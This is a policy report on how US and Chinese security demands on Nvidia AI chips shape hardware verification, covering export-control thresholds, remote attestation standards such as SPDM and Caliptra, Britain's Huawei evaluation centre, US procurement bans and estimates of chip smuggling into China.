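# How US and Chinese security demands on AI chips affect hardware verification and industry standards

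## What each government asks chip makers to prove

Chip assurance is evidence that a chip is genuine, does only what its maker says, and is in the right place with the right user. Since 2025, the US and Chinese governments have both demanded this evidence for AI chips, mostly from the US company Nvidia. Washington wants chip makers to show where exported chips are and who uses them. Beijing wants them to show that the same chips contain no backdoor (a hidden way to reach or control a chip without its owner's consent), tracker, or kill switch (a function that lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely). Because both demands apply to the same hardware, meeting one can make it harder to meet the other.

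### The chips in dispute

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, on thousands of small calculating units at once. Many accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers designed to draw images, and the industry still calls them GPUs. Developers connect thousands of accelerators in a data centre to train a large AI model, and then need more to run it for users.

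A few American designs dominate because few factories can make anything comparable. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. US rules stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC and keep the best chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the roadmaps that Nvidia and its main Chinese rival, Huawei, published in 2025, and estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. The gap in volume was even wider. Even if Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, their total computing power would be about 5 percent of what Nvidia produced. McGuire was arguing against looser controls, but the chip specifications came from the companies themselves. Chinese-made chips had nonetheless cornered their home market by August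 2026, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese firms' purchases depend on what both governments allow, as well as on chip quality.

Five Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the dispute: the H20, H100 and H200, from a generation called Hopper, and the B30A and B300, from its successor, Blackwell. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, rates the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), and the B30A at more than twelve times in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. Their export status has changed often. Washington halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth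 there in one quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

| Chip | What it is | Power (H20 = 1) | Status for China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper chip cut down to fit US limits | 1 | Needs a US licence; Chinese regulators barred imports in 2025; Nvidia no longer ships it |
| H100 | Full Hopper chip, 2022 | about 6 | Eligible for a US licence case by case; Nvidia no longer ships it |
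| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory, 2024 | about 6 | Eligible for a US licence case by case; some Chinese import approvals in August 2026; Nvidia no longer ships it |
| B30A | Cut-down Blackwell chip proposed for China | more than 12 | Washington refused its export in 2025 |
| B300 | Flagship Blackwell chip | about 25 | US licence policy presumes denial |

The ranking is by raw processing power. It would look different for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a trained model can answer users, and by McGuire's figures the H200 has 20 percent more of it than the B30A.

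### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for these chips and decides licence applications. The controls start with a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

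BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current thresholds. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and it has a high performance density, meaning a lot of processing for its area of silicon. Export Compliance Daily reported at the time that, without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The H100 and H200 have a little over three times the TPP of the 4,800 threshold; IFP's figure of almost ten times applies only to the 1,600 threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both tests, which made it 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, according to Tom's Hardware.

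A chip over the threshold can still go abroad if BIS grants a licence, and some less powerful chips qualify for an exception. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2023 that an exception could mean a faster licence or no need for one, depending on the country and the buyer. For the chips in the table, the review policy matters more. An applicant facing a presumption of denial should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review means officials weigh each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, provided their TPP is under 21,000 and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

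BIS also controls exports based on the end user, the organisation that finally receives the chip. ST&R's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is based in Beijing counts as Chinese for this purpose, even if the chips are shipped to Singapore.

End use, the purpose the chip serves, has lately become harder to prove. For years Chinese firms could lawfully rent American chips in foreign data centres because BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) limited this practice in November 2026, citing remote arrangements in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an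 exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP (the output of roughly 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

The rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. Shipping it from Malaysia to China is a re-export, and passing it to another firm inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer; either may need its own licence. Diversion means moving a chip, after a lawful sale, to a place or user the rules forbid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls presuppose that someone can verify the end user and end use after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing so. BIS has to enforce the controls with very limited resources.

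### One server, two questions

Suppose an American company sells a server with eight H200 chips, under licence, to a cloud company in Malaysia. A year later an official in Washington wants to know where the chips are and who uses them.

For the first part, the cloud company could let an inspector in with a list of serial numbers or allow a check over the network. In a network check, called remote attestation, each chip signs a message with its own secret key, so an outside party can confirm which chip it is and what firmware (its built-in control software) it runs. To check location, a trusted computer at a known place nearby sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the computer. If the computer is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules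 out China, though it doesn't give the chip's address.

Location checks don't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that works all day for a customer in Shanghai passes every one of them. To identify the user, the cloud company has to produce its customer records, and somebody has to find out who owns those customers. Eight H200s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, around one percent of the amount that triggers the November 2026 rule, so an official would also need to know what else the same customers rent.

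The buyer's government worries instead that the server might send data to, or take commands from, someone other than its owner. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, raised this concern with Nvidia when it summoned the company in July 2025, but a ministry in Kuala Lumpur might equally raise it. Relevant evidence would include a full record of the traffic leaving the server, firmware source code that the buyer's engineers can read and match to what the chip runs, and a list of everyone able to sign a firmware update. A laboratory might also examine the silicon. Even together, these would not prove that the chip has no hidden function, because a month of clean traffic, for example, cannot rule out a function that waits for a signal. They can only increase confidence that none exists, whereas an engineer can establish that a chip is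 near a particular computer.

Evidence gathered for one government may be of little use to the other, as the laboratory test that BIS attached to H200 licences shows. Before export, an outside lab must check samples from each shipment and confirm the performance and functions that the exporter described in its application. The test does not include a search for functions that the exporter did not describe. The lab must also have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. The lab is therefore independent of Nvidia, but Chinese officials have little reason to think it is independent of the US government.

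The features that make a location check hard to cheat are also ones a suspicious buyer dislikes. The chip should reply whenever the trusted computer challenges it, using a key that the owner cannot copy and a function that the owner cannot secretly alter. The buyer therefore owns a chip that responds to a foreign party and that the buyer cannot fully control. If the maker adds the function through a firmware update, the update also shows the buyer that the maker can change the chip's behaviour after the sale.

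Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that a timed reply requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch and exposes none of the data on the chip. This is technically correct, and Ansari's taxonomy likewise separates mechanisms that monitor or verify from those that enforce; a kill switch would be an enforcement mechanism. But a buyer who cannot inspect the firmware has to trust the maker that the function does nothing more than reply. Nvidia denied in 2025 that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. Transformer reported that the company treated both worries as the same commercial problem, a loss of trust among customers abroad.

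### Practice, standard, regulation and statute

News about chip security often fails to distinguish between commitments that are binding to very different degrees. A company's practice is voluntary, and the company can stop it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an example. Announced in December 2025, the software lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

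An industry standard is a published specification that several companies have agreed on, so that an outsider can test any maker's product against the same text. It is not binding until a contract or law refers to it. In July 2025, American trade associations were still asking for a review of feasibility and standardisation before Congress legislated on chip location. The associations stood to benefit from delay, but their request also had a practical basis. Without a standard, a regulator has to write its own technical requirement or accept each company's method.

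A regulation is legally binding, and an agency can issue one quickly under powers that a legislature has granted. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect on the day it was published, without prior public comment. Agencies can reverse themselves almost as easily. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Beijing controlled H200 imports by approving deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent case by case, James reported.

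BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a statute that the agency cannot repeal. Congress enacted it as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification for exported AI chips, have been trying to attach it to the NDAA too. It had not been enacted by 3 December 2026, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of China chip measures to the defence package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The committee text of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", a term that covers software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits. The department would choose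 among these by regulation.

### What would count as a result

Does pressure of this kind bring faster verification from industry, heavier policy from governments, or both in sequence?

Faster verification would mean that a working check for commercially available chips, or a published standard for such a check, arrives sooner than commercial demand alone would have produced it. Someone other than the maker must be able to run the check, and it must be able to produce results unfavorable to the maker. A press statement denying backdoors does not qualify, nor does a monitoring tool whose results only the maker and its customer see. Government demands may not explain the timing, because cloud companies had their own reasons to want proof of what their hardware was running.

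A new licence requirement, import refusal or sales ban would be a sign of heavier policy alone if it left outsiders knowing no more about any chip than before. A halt in trade caused by policy would also count, even though it removes the immediate need to verify new shipments.

The dates and wording would show whether the tool or the requirement came first. If a company offers a tool voluntarily and a government later makes that tool, or one with the same function, a condition of sale, then industry supplied the tool and policy made it compulsory. If a usable tool appears only after the requirement, the mandate is the more plausible reason the tool exists.

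## Before 2025: hardware checks made for cloud operators and governments

Engineers could check a chip's identity and firmware remotely well before Washington and Beijing made their demands of Nvidia. Cloud companies and their suppliers built most of the tools between 2017 and 2024 to check the parts they were buying. Over roughly the same period, Britain and the United States had to decide whether to trust Chinese equipment. Britain inspected it for a decade, and the United States mostly refused to buy it.

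### Remote attestation, step by step

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) defined the roles in remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The attester is the device that provides evidence about itself, and the verifier examines that evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for instance, whether to let the device join a network. The verifier also needs an endorser to vouch for the device's keys and a reference value provider to supply the correct firmware measurements. The manufacturer typically fills both roles.

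The process starts at manufacture, when each chip either generates a private key or has one copied into it by the factory. The maker then signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature was made with the private key. The private key is stored in the chip's root of trust, the small part that holds its secrets and checks the first code it runs. All later checks depend on the root of trust.

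Each time the chip starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. That firmware then hashes the next piece, and so on. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, permanent read-only code measures (hashes) the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. The earlier stage signs or locks away each measurement so that altered code cannot change its own measurement.

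To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number the device could not have predicted. The chip signs the nonce together with its hashes. The verifier then checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the signature matches the certified key, and that the hashes match the reference values.

A toy example shows how these checks work together. Suppose the correct bootloader hashes to 12 and the correct main firmware to 25. The maker has published these two hashes and a public key made of the numbers 3 and 33. The chip's private key is 7.

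1. The verifier sends the nonce 31.
2. The chip adds 12, 25 and 31 to get 68, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2.
3. To sign, the chip raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The signature is 29.
4. The verifier receives the two hashes, the nonce and the signature. It raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, the same as for the numbers in the report, so the signature is valid.
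5. The hashes 12 and 25 match the published values, and the chip passes.

Suppose someone has altered the main firmware, so it hashes to 26 instead. The sum is 69, the remainder 3 and the signature 9. The signature is valid, but the maker did not publish 26 as a value, so the chip fails. If the server's operator changes the 26 to 25 before forwarding the report, the numbers in it leave a remainder of 2 while the signature still gives 3, and the check fails. A report from before the alteration also fails, because it contains an old nonce. Real systems use hashes of 256 bits or more, combine the values more securely than by adding them, and use keys so large that nobody can feasibly work out the private half from the public one.

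### What a passing report proves

A pass shows that something holding this chip's private key signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, and that the chip's trusted code recorded the expected firmware. But as Birkholz and colleagues pointed out, a nonce dates the signature and not the measurement, which may have been taken at the last restart, and the device's state can change just after it signs.

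Passing the check does not rule out a hidden function in the chip's design, because the hashes cover code and settings but not circuits. Official firmware with a backdoor would also pass, because the chip's maker supplies the reference values. To find the backdoor, somebody would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces the file with the published hash.

The root of trust is a gap too. Birkholz and colleagues use the term mainly for parts that produce no evidence about themselves, so that someone else has to vouch for them. A scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) makes this concrete. As Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out, each device has a unique secret, and at every start a small engine can combine it with the first code like this:

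device identifier = H(secret ‖ H(first code))

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the engine joins the two values end to end. If malware replaces the first code, the identifier changes, and the malware cannot recover the old one. A legitimate update also changes the identifier. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, lets manufacturers update the engine itself in some devices, but the engine does not measure itself, so those updates do not show up in the identifier. The group's specification states that customers must "inherently" trust the protections around such updates. That is reasonable for customers who already trust the manufacturer, but it doesn't help those who suspect that the manufacturer, or its government, is the attacker.

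A government that distrusts a chip's owner can't rely on attestation if the owner can extract the private key, and physical possession makes many attacks easier. Birkholz and colleagues noted that a verifier may therefore trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, is designed with some physical attacks in mind. Its threat model, in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, includes an attacker who probes the chip's pins or disturbs its power supply, but excludes one who opens the package. A smuggler would have more time and freedom to open the package than an intruder at a cloud company, which keeps its chips behind locked doors.

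An ordinary attestation report also contains no location, so a location check has to time the reply as well.

### Who asked for the standards

Sponsors' stated reasons for these standards had little to do with export controls. One of the earliest documents came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical guidelines for federal agencies that many companies also follow. NIST (2017) published a draft on protecting firmware from "potentially destructive" attacks, and the final version, SP 800-193, followed a year later. According to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), SP 800-193 describes how a computer can prevent unauthorised changes to its firmware, detect those that occur and recover from them. It gave manufacturers and suppliers written guidance, which buyers could also use to plan purchases. It was still the current edition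 at the end of 2024.

DICE was designed for cheap connected devices and was later used in data-centre chips. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* (2018) described it as newly released and aimed at the Internet of Things. Many such devices had no trusted platform module, the separate security chip found in most PCs. DICE's sponsor, the Trusted Computing Group, gave the same reason for the scheme in *New TCG guidance creates low-cost attestation architecture to establish trust in devices* (2022), which predicted more than 30 billion connected devices by 2030.

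Cloud companies' own demands are clearest in the work of the Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. OCP issued attestation requirements in November 2020. The current version, *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, ed., 2023), had contributors from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Intel, Broadcom and other companies. A cloud server contains parts from many suppliers around the world. Operators could not rely on purchase contracts alone, and they had no standard automatic way to check, for example, whether a network adapter still ran the firmware its manufacturer had installed. Under the requirements, designers should assume that factory networks are "fully compromised". A device's owner can also add to or replace the manufacturer's chain of certificates, so that later checks can rely on the owner's certificates instead.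 This gives the manufacturer less control over who can vouch for a device, although the device's identity is still set during manufacture.

For such checks, a server and its parts need a common set of messages, which SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) supplies. SPDM comes from DMTF, an association of companies that sets standards for managing computer systems. The contributors to DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019) came from eleven companies, including Intel, AMD, Dell, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the network company Mellanox, which Nvidia bought the next year. A server uses SPDM to request a part's certificates and firmware measurements and to send it a challenge. In version 1.0, however, support for all three requests was optional, so a part could comply with the standard without being able to prove anything about itself, unless a customer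 insisted on more. OCP's 2023 revision added its own profile of SPDM. Suppliers presented adoption as a response to customers. In a statement that DMTF published, for example, Broadcom promised buyers of its storage and network products attestation and secure boot. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2024) shows that by December 2024 the current version was 1.3 and a draft of 1.4 was out for comment. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

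The IETF's RATS architecture, published in January 2023, is an informational document that defines a common vocabulary rather than a protocol, so products cannot be tested for compliance with it as they can with SPDM. Its five authors worked for Microsoft, Intel, Huawei, the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT and a small software firm, so engineers from American and Chinese companies had already agreed on what an attester and a verifier are. The document's seven use cases include bank-style release of confidential data, control of a power grid, and protecting an AI model from the customer who owns the device it runs on, but none involves locating a device.

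AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022 in response to the variety of roots of trust that chip makers were using. Washington first imposed broad controls on AI chips that month, but the founders gave reasons other than the controls. They wanted to support confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a chip is processing it, even from the company that runs the data centre. In the Open Compute Project (OCP) paper *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, they also complained that security features varied from chip to chip. Russinovich made the same case for Microsoft in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. Microsoft had contributed an earlier security design, Cerberus, to OCP in 2017.

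The cloud companies also had the buying power to make suppliers comply. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a commentary based on conversations with engineers, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a root of trust based on Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller supplied to their data centres. Such a requirement would have advanced hardware verification without government involvement.

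Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are open, so a government can read both without the maker's permission. CHIPS Alliance (2022), an open-hardware consortium, took over the code in December 2022. Shah (2024) reported in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* that the founders finished version 1.0 in April 2024. Version 2.1 of the hardware design followed in October 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). A reader cannot tell from the code whether a factory built that design into a particular chip without adding anything. CHIPS Alliance explicitly left integration at the factory, physical countermeasures and certification outside the project. Caliptra is also only one small block of an AI chip, and the maker keeps the rest secret.

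OCP's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), launched in 2023, has outside security firms review device firmware so that cloud companies don't each have to commission a review of the same product. In an early example, Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of testing by two consultants, who found a high-risk flaw in the permanent code that checks firmware. The flaw would have let a malicious chip around Caliptra present a clean file for checking and then load a different one. The consultants also found ways to corrupt the records that Caliptra's attestation depended on.

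The Caliptra team fixed every reported flaw by 13 October 2023, and the firm retested the fixes. This was a real check by outsiders, and its published results were unfavourable to the product, but its scope was small. The code contained hundreds of passages that switched off the programming language's memory protections, and Kisliakov and colleagues did not have time to review them all. They looked at the hardware design only where they needed to. Reviewing the firmware of a complete AI accelerator would take far more than 30 days.

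### Attestation on the H100

The H100 brought remote attestation to Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia announced the chip in 2022, calling it the first GPU to support confidential computing. Customers could try the feature in 2023, and Nvidia released it generally in 2024. Attestation exists because a hospital or bank renting a GPU wants evidence that the chip is genuine and running in a protected mode before sending it data.

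The H100 follows the steps described above. Nvidia gives each chip a unique key at manufacture. The driver, running in a protected area of the server's main processor, opens an SPDM session and requests a signed report. A verifier then checks that the certificate is valid and that Nvidia has not revoked it, and compares the measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference values. A customer can use Nvidia's online service as the verifier or run open-source software on its own machine.

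Even in the second case, the customer depends on Nvidia for nearly everything that makes the result meaningful. Nvidia certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and maintains the list of revoked certificates. In RATS terms, it is both endorser and reference value provider, and it can also be the verifier. A cloud customer worried about a dishonest data centre can accept this, but the result offers little to a regulator in Beijing who is worried about Nvidia. A regulator in Washington learns that an H100 is genuine but not which country it is in.

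Still, a working check of identity and firmware was on sale before either government made its 2025 demands, so those demands can't have led to it. They could only speed up work on what was missing: a location check, independent reference values, or an inspection of the chip's design.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain had already tried to inspect equipment from a supplier whose home government it distrusted. In 2005, the telecoms company BT chose Huawei as a supplier for its national network. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. They read Huawei's source code, tested its products and reported flaws to the network operators and to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

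Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board from 2014, and it published a report every year. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. These arrangements went much further than attestation, because the inspectors had the source code, the equipment and years to study them.

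From 2015 to 2017, the board concluded each year that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In July 2018 it could offer only limited assurance. A central problem was that inspectors could not rebuild Huawei's software from the source code and get the same file that operators had installed, so they could not be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The hash comparison in remote attestation has the same weakness. A matching hash identifies a file, but a verifier can learn what the file does only if someone can trace it to readable source code.

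The board's March 2019 report was harsher, recording no material progress on the previous year's problems and again offering only limited assurance. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors counted 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, some of them old enough to have known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on such risks, attributed the defects to poor engineering, not Chinese state interference. The October 2020 report again gave limited assurance and disclosed that the inspectors had found a vulnerability of national significance in 2019.

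By then the British government had decided to exclude the company. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the sensitive core of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. In May, the US government restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that Huawei would have to redesign its products around different parts, and that these would be less reliable and harder to assess. In July, British ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

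Inspection probably delayed the ban by giving ministers a way to manage a supplier on which BT already depended. It also helped prepare for the ban, because findings from 2018 onwards made it hard to argue that Huawei's equipment was well understood. But no report found a backdoor, and the immediate trigger for the ban was a US export rule. A decade of access to source code gave inspectors detailed knowledge of Huawei's flaws but could not settle doubts about its loyalty. Ministers might well have excluded Huawei even if its engineering had been good, because their security advisers also worried about Chinese law and about the UK depending on a single supplier.

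### Procurement bans in the United States

American legislators had rejected the British approach years earlier. In 2012 the House intelligence committee investigated Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of network equipment. Both companies had proposed having outsiders evaluate their products. The committee replied that evaluating one product in one configuration reveals little about the next, and that it is nearly impossible to find a flaw that a capable insider has planted in a complex system. It advised the government to keep the two companies' equipment out of sensitive systems.

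Congress wrote a version of that advice into section 889 of the defence bill for the 2019 financial year, which also contains the Export Control Reform Act. From August 2019, federal agencies could not buy equipment or services that relied on telecoms gear from Huawei or ZTE, or on certain gear from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make radios and surveillance cameras. From August 2020, they could not contract with a company that used such gear, even if it did not use the gear for the contracted work.

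Section 889 bans equipment by its maker, so a clean laboratory test does not help a listed company. The one exception based on function covers equipment that cannot redirect or read users' data. Enforcement relies mainly on paperwork, and the law created no new way to examine a device. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses, which the procurement rules define as a search of information it already has, with no audit required.

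Section 5949 of the defence bill for the 2023 financial year applies the same method to chips. From December 2027, it will bar agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors for other companies, and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. A chip is much harder to find than a Huawei router. It may be in a power supply inside a server, with no name visible to the buyer, and the contractor at the top of the supply chain may never have dealt with the company that chose it. Congress still let contractors rely on their suppliers' certificates, again without an independent audit.

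In these cases, the US government mostly excluded hardware instead of inspecting it. But Section 5949 created a need for evidence of where chips come from. The law required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for tracing the government's chips. In May 2024, the officials who write federal procurement rules said they were considering whether to make suppliers identify the companies and sites that had designed, made, packaged and tested each chip. At the end of 2024, this requirement was still only under consideration, and the ban was three years from taking effect.

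## October 2022 to July 2025: chip controls, smuggling and the Chip Security Act

On 7 October 2022, two months before Congress voted to keep Chinese chips out of federal electronics, BIS issued a rule to restrict China's access to American AI chips. It required a licence to send China any chip that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the loss of computing performance at only 10 to 30 percent in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

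In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and adopted the thresholds that still apply, which covered both chips. The rule also required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, because BIS wanted to stop them from setting up data centres abroad to train AI models.

That requirement depended on what the exporter knew at the time of sale. Other sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, so a Chinese buyer who could pass as a Malaysian company could get H100s without any official examining the deal. BIS published a longer list of warning signs for exporters. But as Grunewald and Fist pointed out, the law gave exporters a reason to know as little as possible. Only wilful violations were crimes, and BIS was reportedly reluctant to fine a company that had not known about a breach.

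### BIS asks about technical exemptions

In the 2023 rule, BIS also asked the public to suggest technical features that could exempt a chip from control. It was looking for ways to allow sales of powerful chips that customers could not combine in the numbers needed to train a large, dangerous model.

In an example BIS gave, a maker could sell a fixed set of up to 256 accelerators that exchanged data freely with one another but communicated with anything outside the set at no more than one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each chip would sign its messages with a private key held in a tamper-proof root of trust, so that neighbouring chips could identify members of the set.

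The limit would matter because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. An H100 can send that to its neighbours in about half a second, but at one gigabyte a second it would take 200 seconds, and a training run normally needs many thousands of such exchanges. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described one called DiLoCo, which needed about 500 times less communication between groups of chips, although they tested it only on small models.

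BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, time to market and demand. It asked about limiting what a chip could do and did not ask about location.

### The first proposals for checks on the chip

Two think tanks published detailed answers in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a current operating licence, a digital key that the maker or a regulator renewed periodically. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if it found that the owner had bought the chip illegally. The chip could also attest to facts about its workload, such as how much computation a training run had used, without revealing the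 user's data.

CNAS argued that none of this required secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. That may be right, but even a disclosed operating licence works as a kill switch.

Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the features the proposal needed, but their makers had not designed them to withstand a well-resourced attacker in possession of the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add that protection. Until then, it favoured making chips tamper-evident, so that an attack would leave marks an inspector could find. Even a finished system would need a way to track who owned the chips and, in some cases, physical inspections. CNAS also wanted public prizes for finding flaws, and extensive testing before anyone relied on the mechanisms in China.

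It recommended that the Commerce Department encourage companies to do this work by promising better access to export markets to those that built the agreed features. For example, the department could relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk Chinese customers. Companies would then gain sales by offering verification, whereas the 2025 legislation would make verification a condition of sales they were already making.

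RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, answered BIS's question even more directly. The subtitle of *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, repeated BIS's phrase "technical solutions to exempt items". The paper examined two designs. The first, much like BIS's example, was a fixed set of chips with restricted connections outside the set. The second, offline licensing, would give each chip an allowance of computation, after which the owner would need a new licence to keep using it. The paper presented both as complements to export controls, not replacements.

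An early critic, the blogger struct (2024), compared the two proposals to digital rights management, which publishers use to restrict what customers do with films and games they have paid for. The comparison fits the licensing designs well but location checks less well, since an owner who fails a location check can still use the chip. By the time Congress took up the subject, location had become the main request, largely because of journalists' findings about smuggling.

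### Estimates of smuggling

In August 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a company in eastern China had obtained about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped the buyer create a shell company there, with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips temporarily in case Nvidia's staff inspected them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia. Some weeks after delivery, the chips left for China. Nvidia did more than the law required but missed the diversion because it checked only once, before the chips moved.

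Grunewald and Fist used such reports to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for AI training that year, but the share could have been from 1 to 40 percent.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server builders and divert some of what they buy. Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown a range of plausible values, sampled from those ranges at random many times, and recorded the spread of results.

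The estimate is so uncertain because its inputs have wide ranges. In the part of the model that Epoch AI later adopted, between 38 and 150 vendors in China each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which gives an annual total of anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. The vendor count has some support, since reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had each found roughly 70 to 100 sellers. The figures for sales per vendor come from a few interviews with people who may have had reasons to exaggerate.

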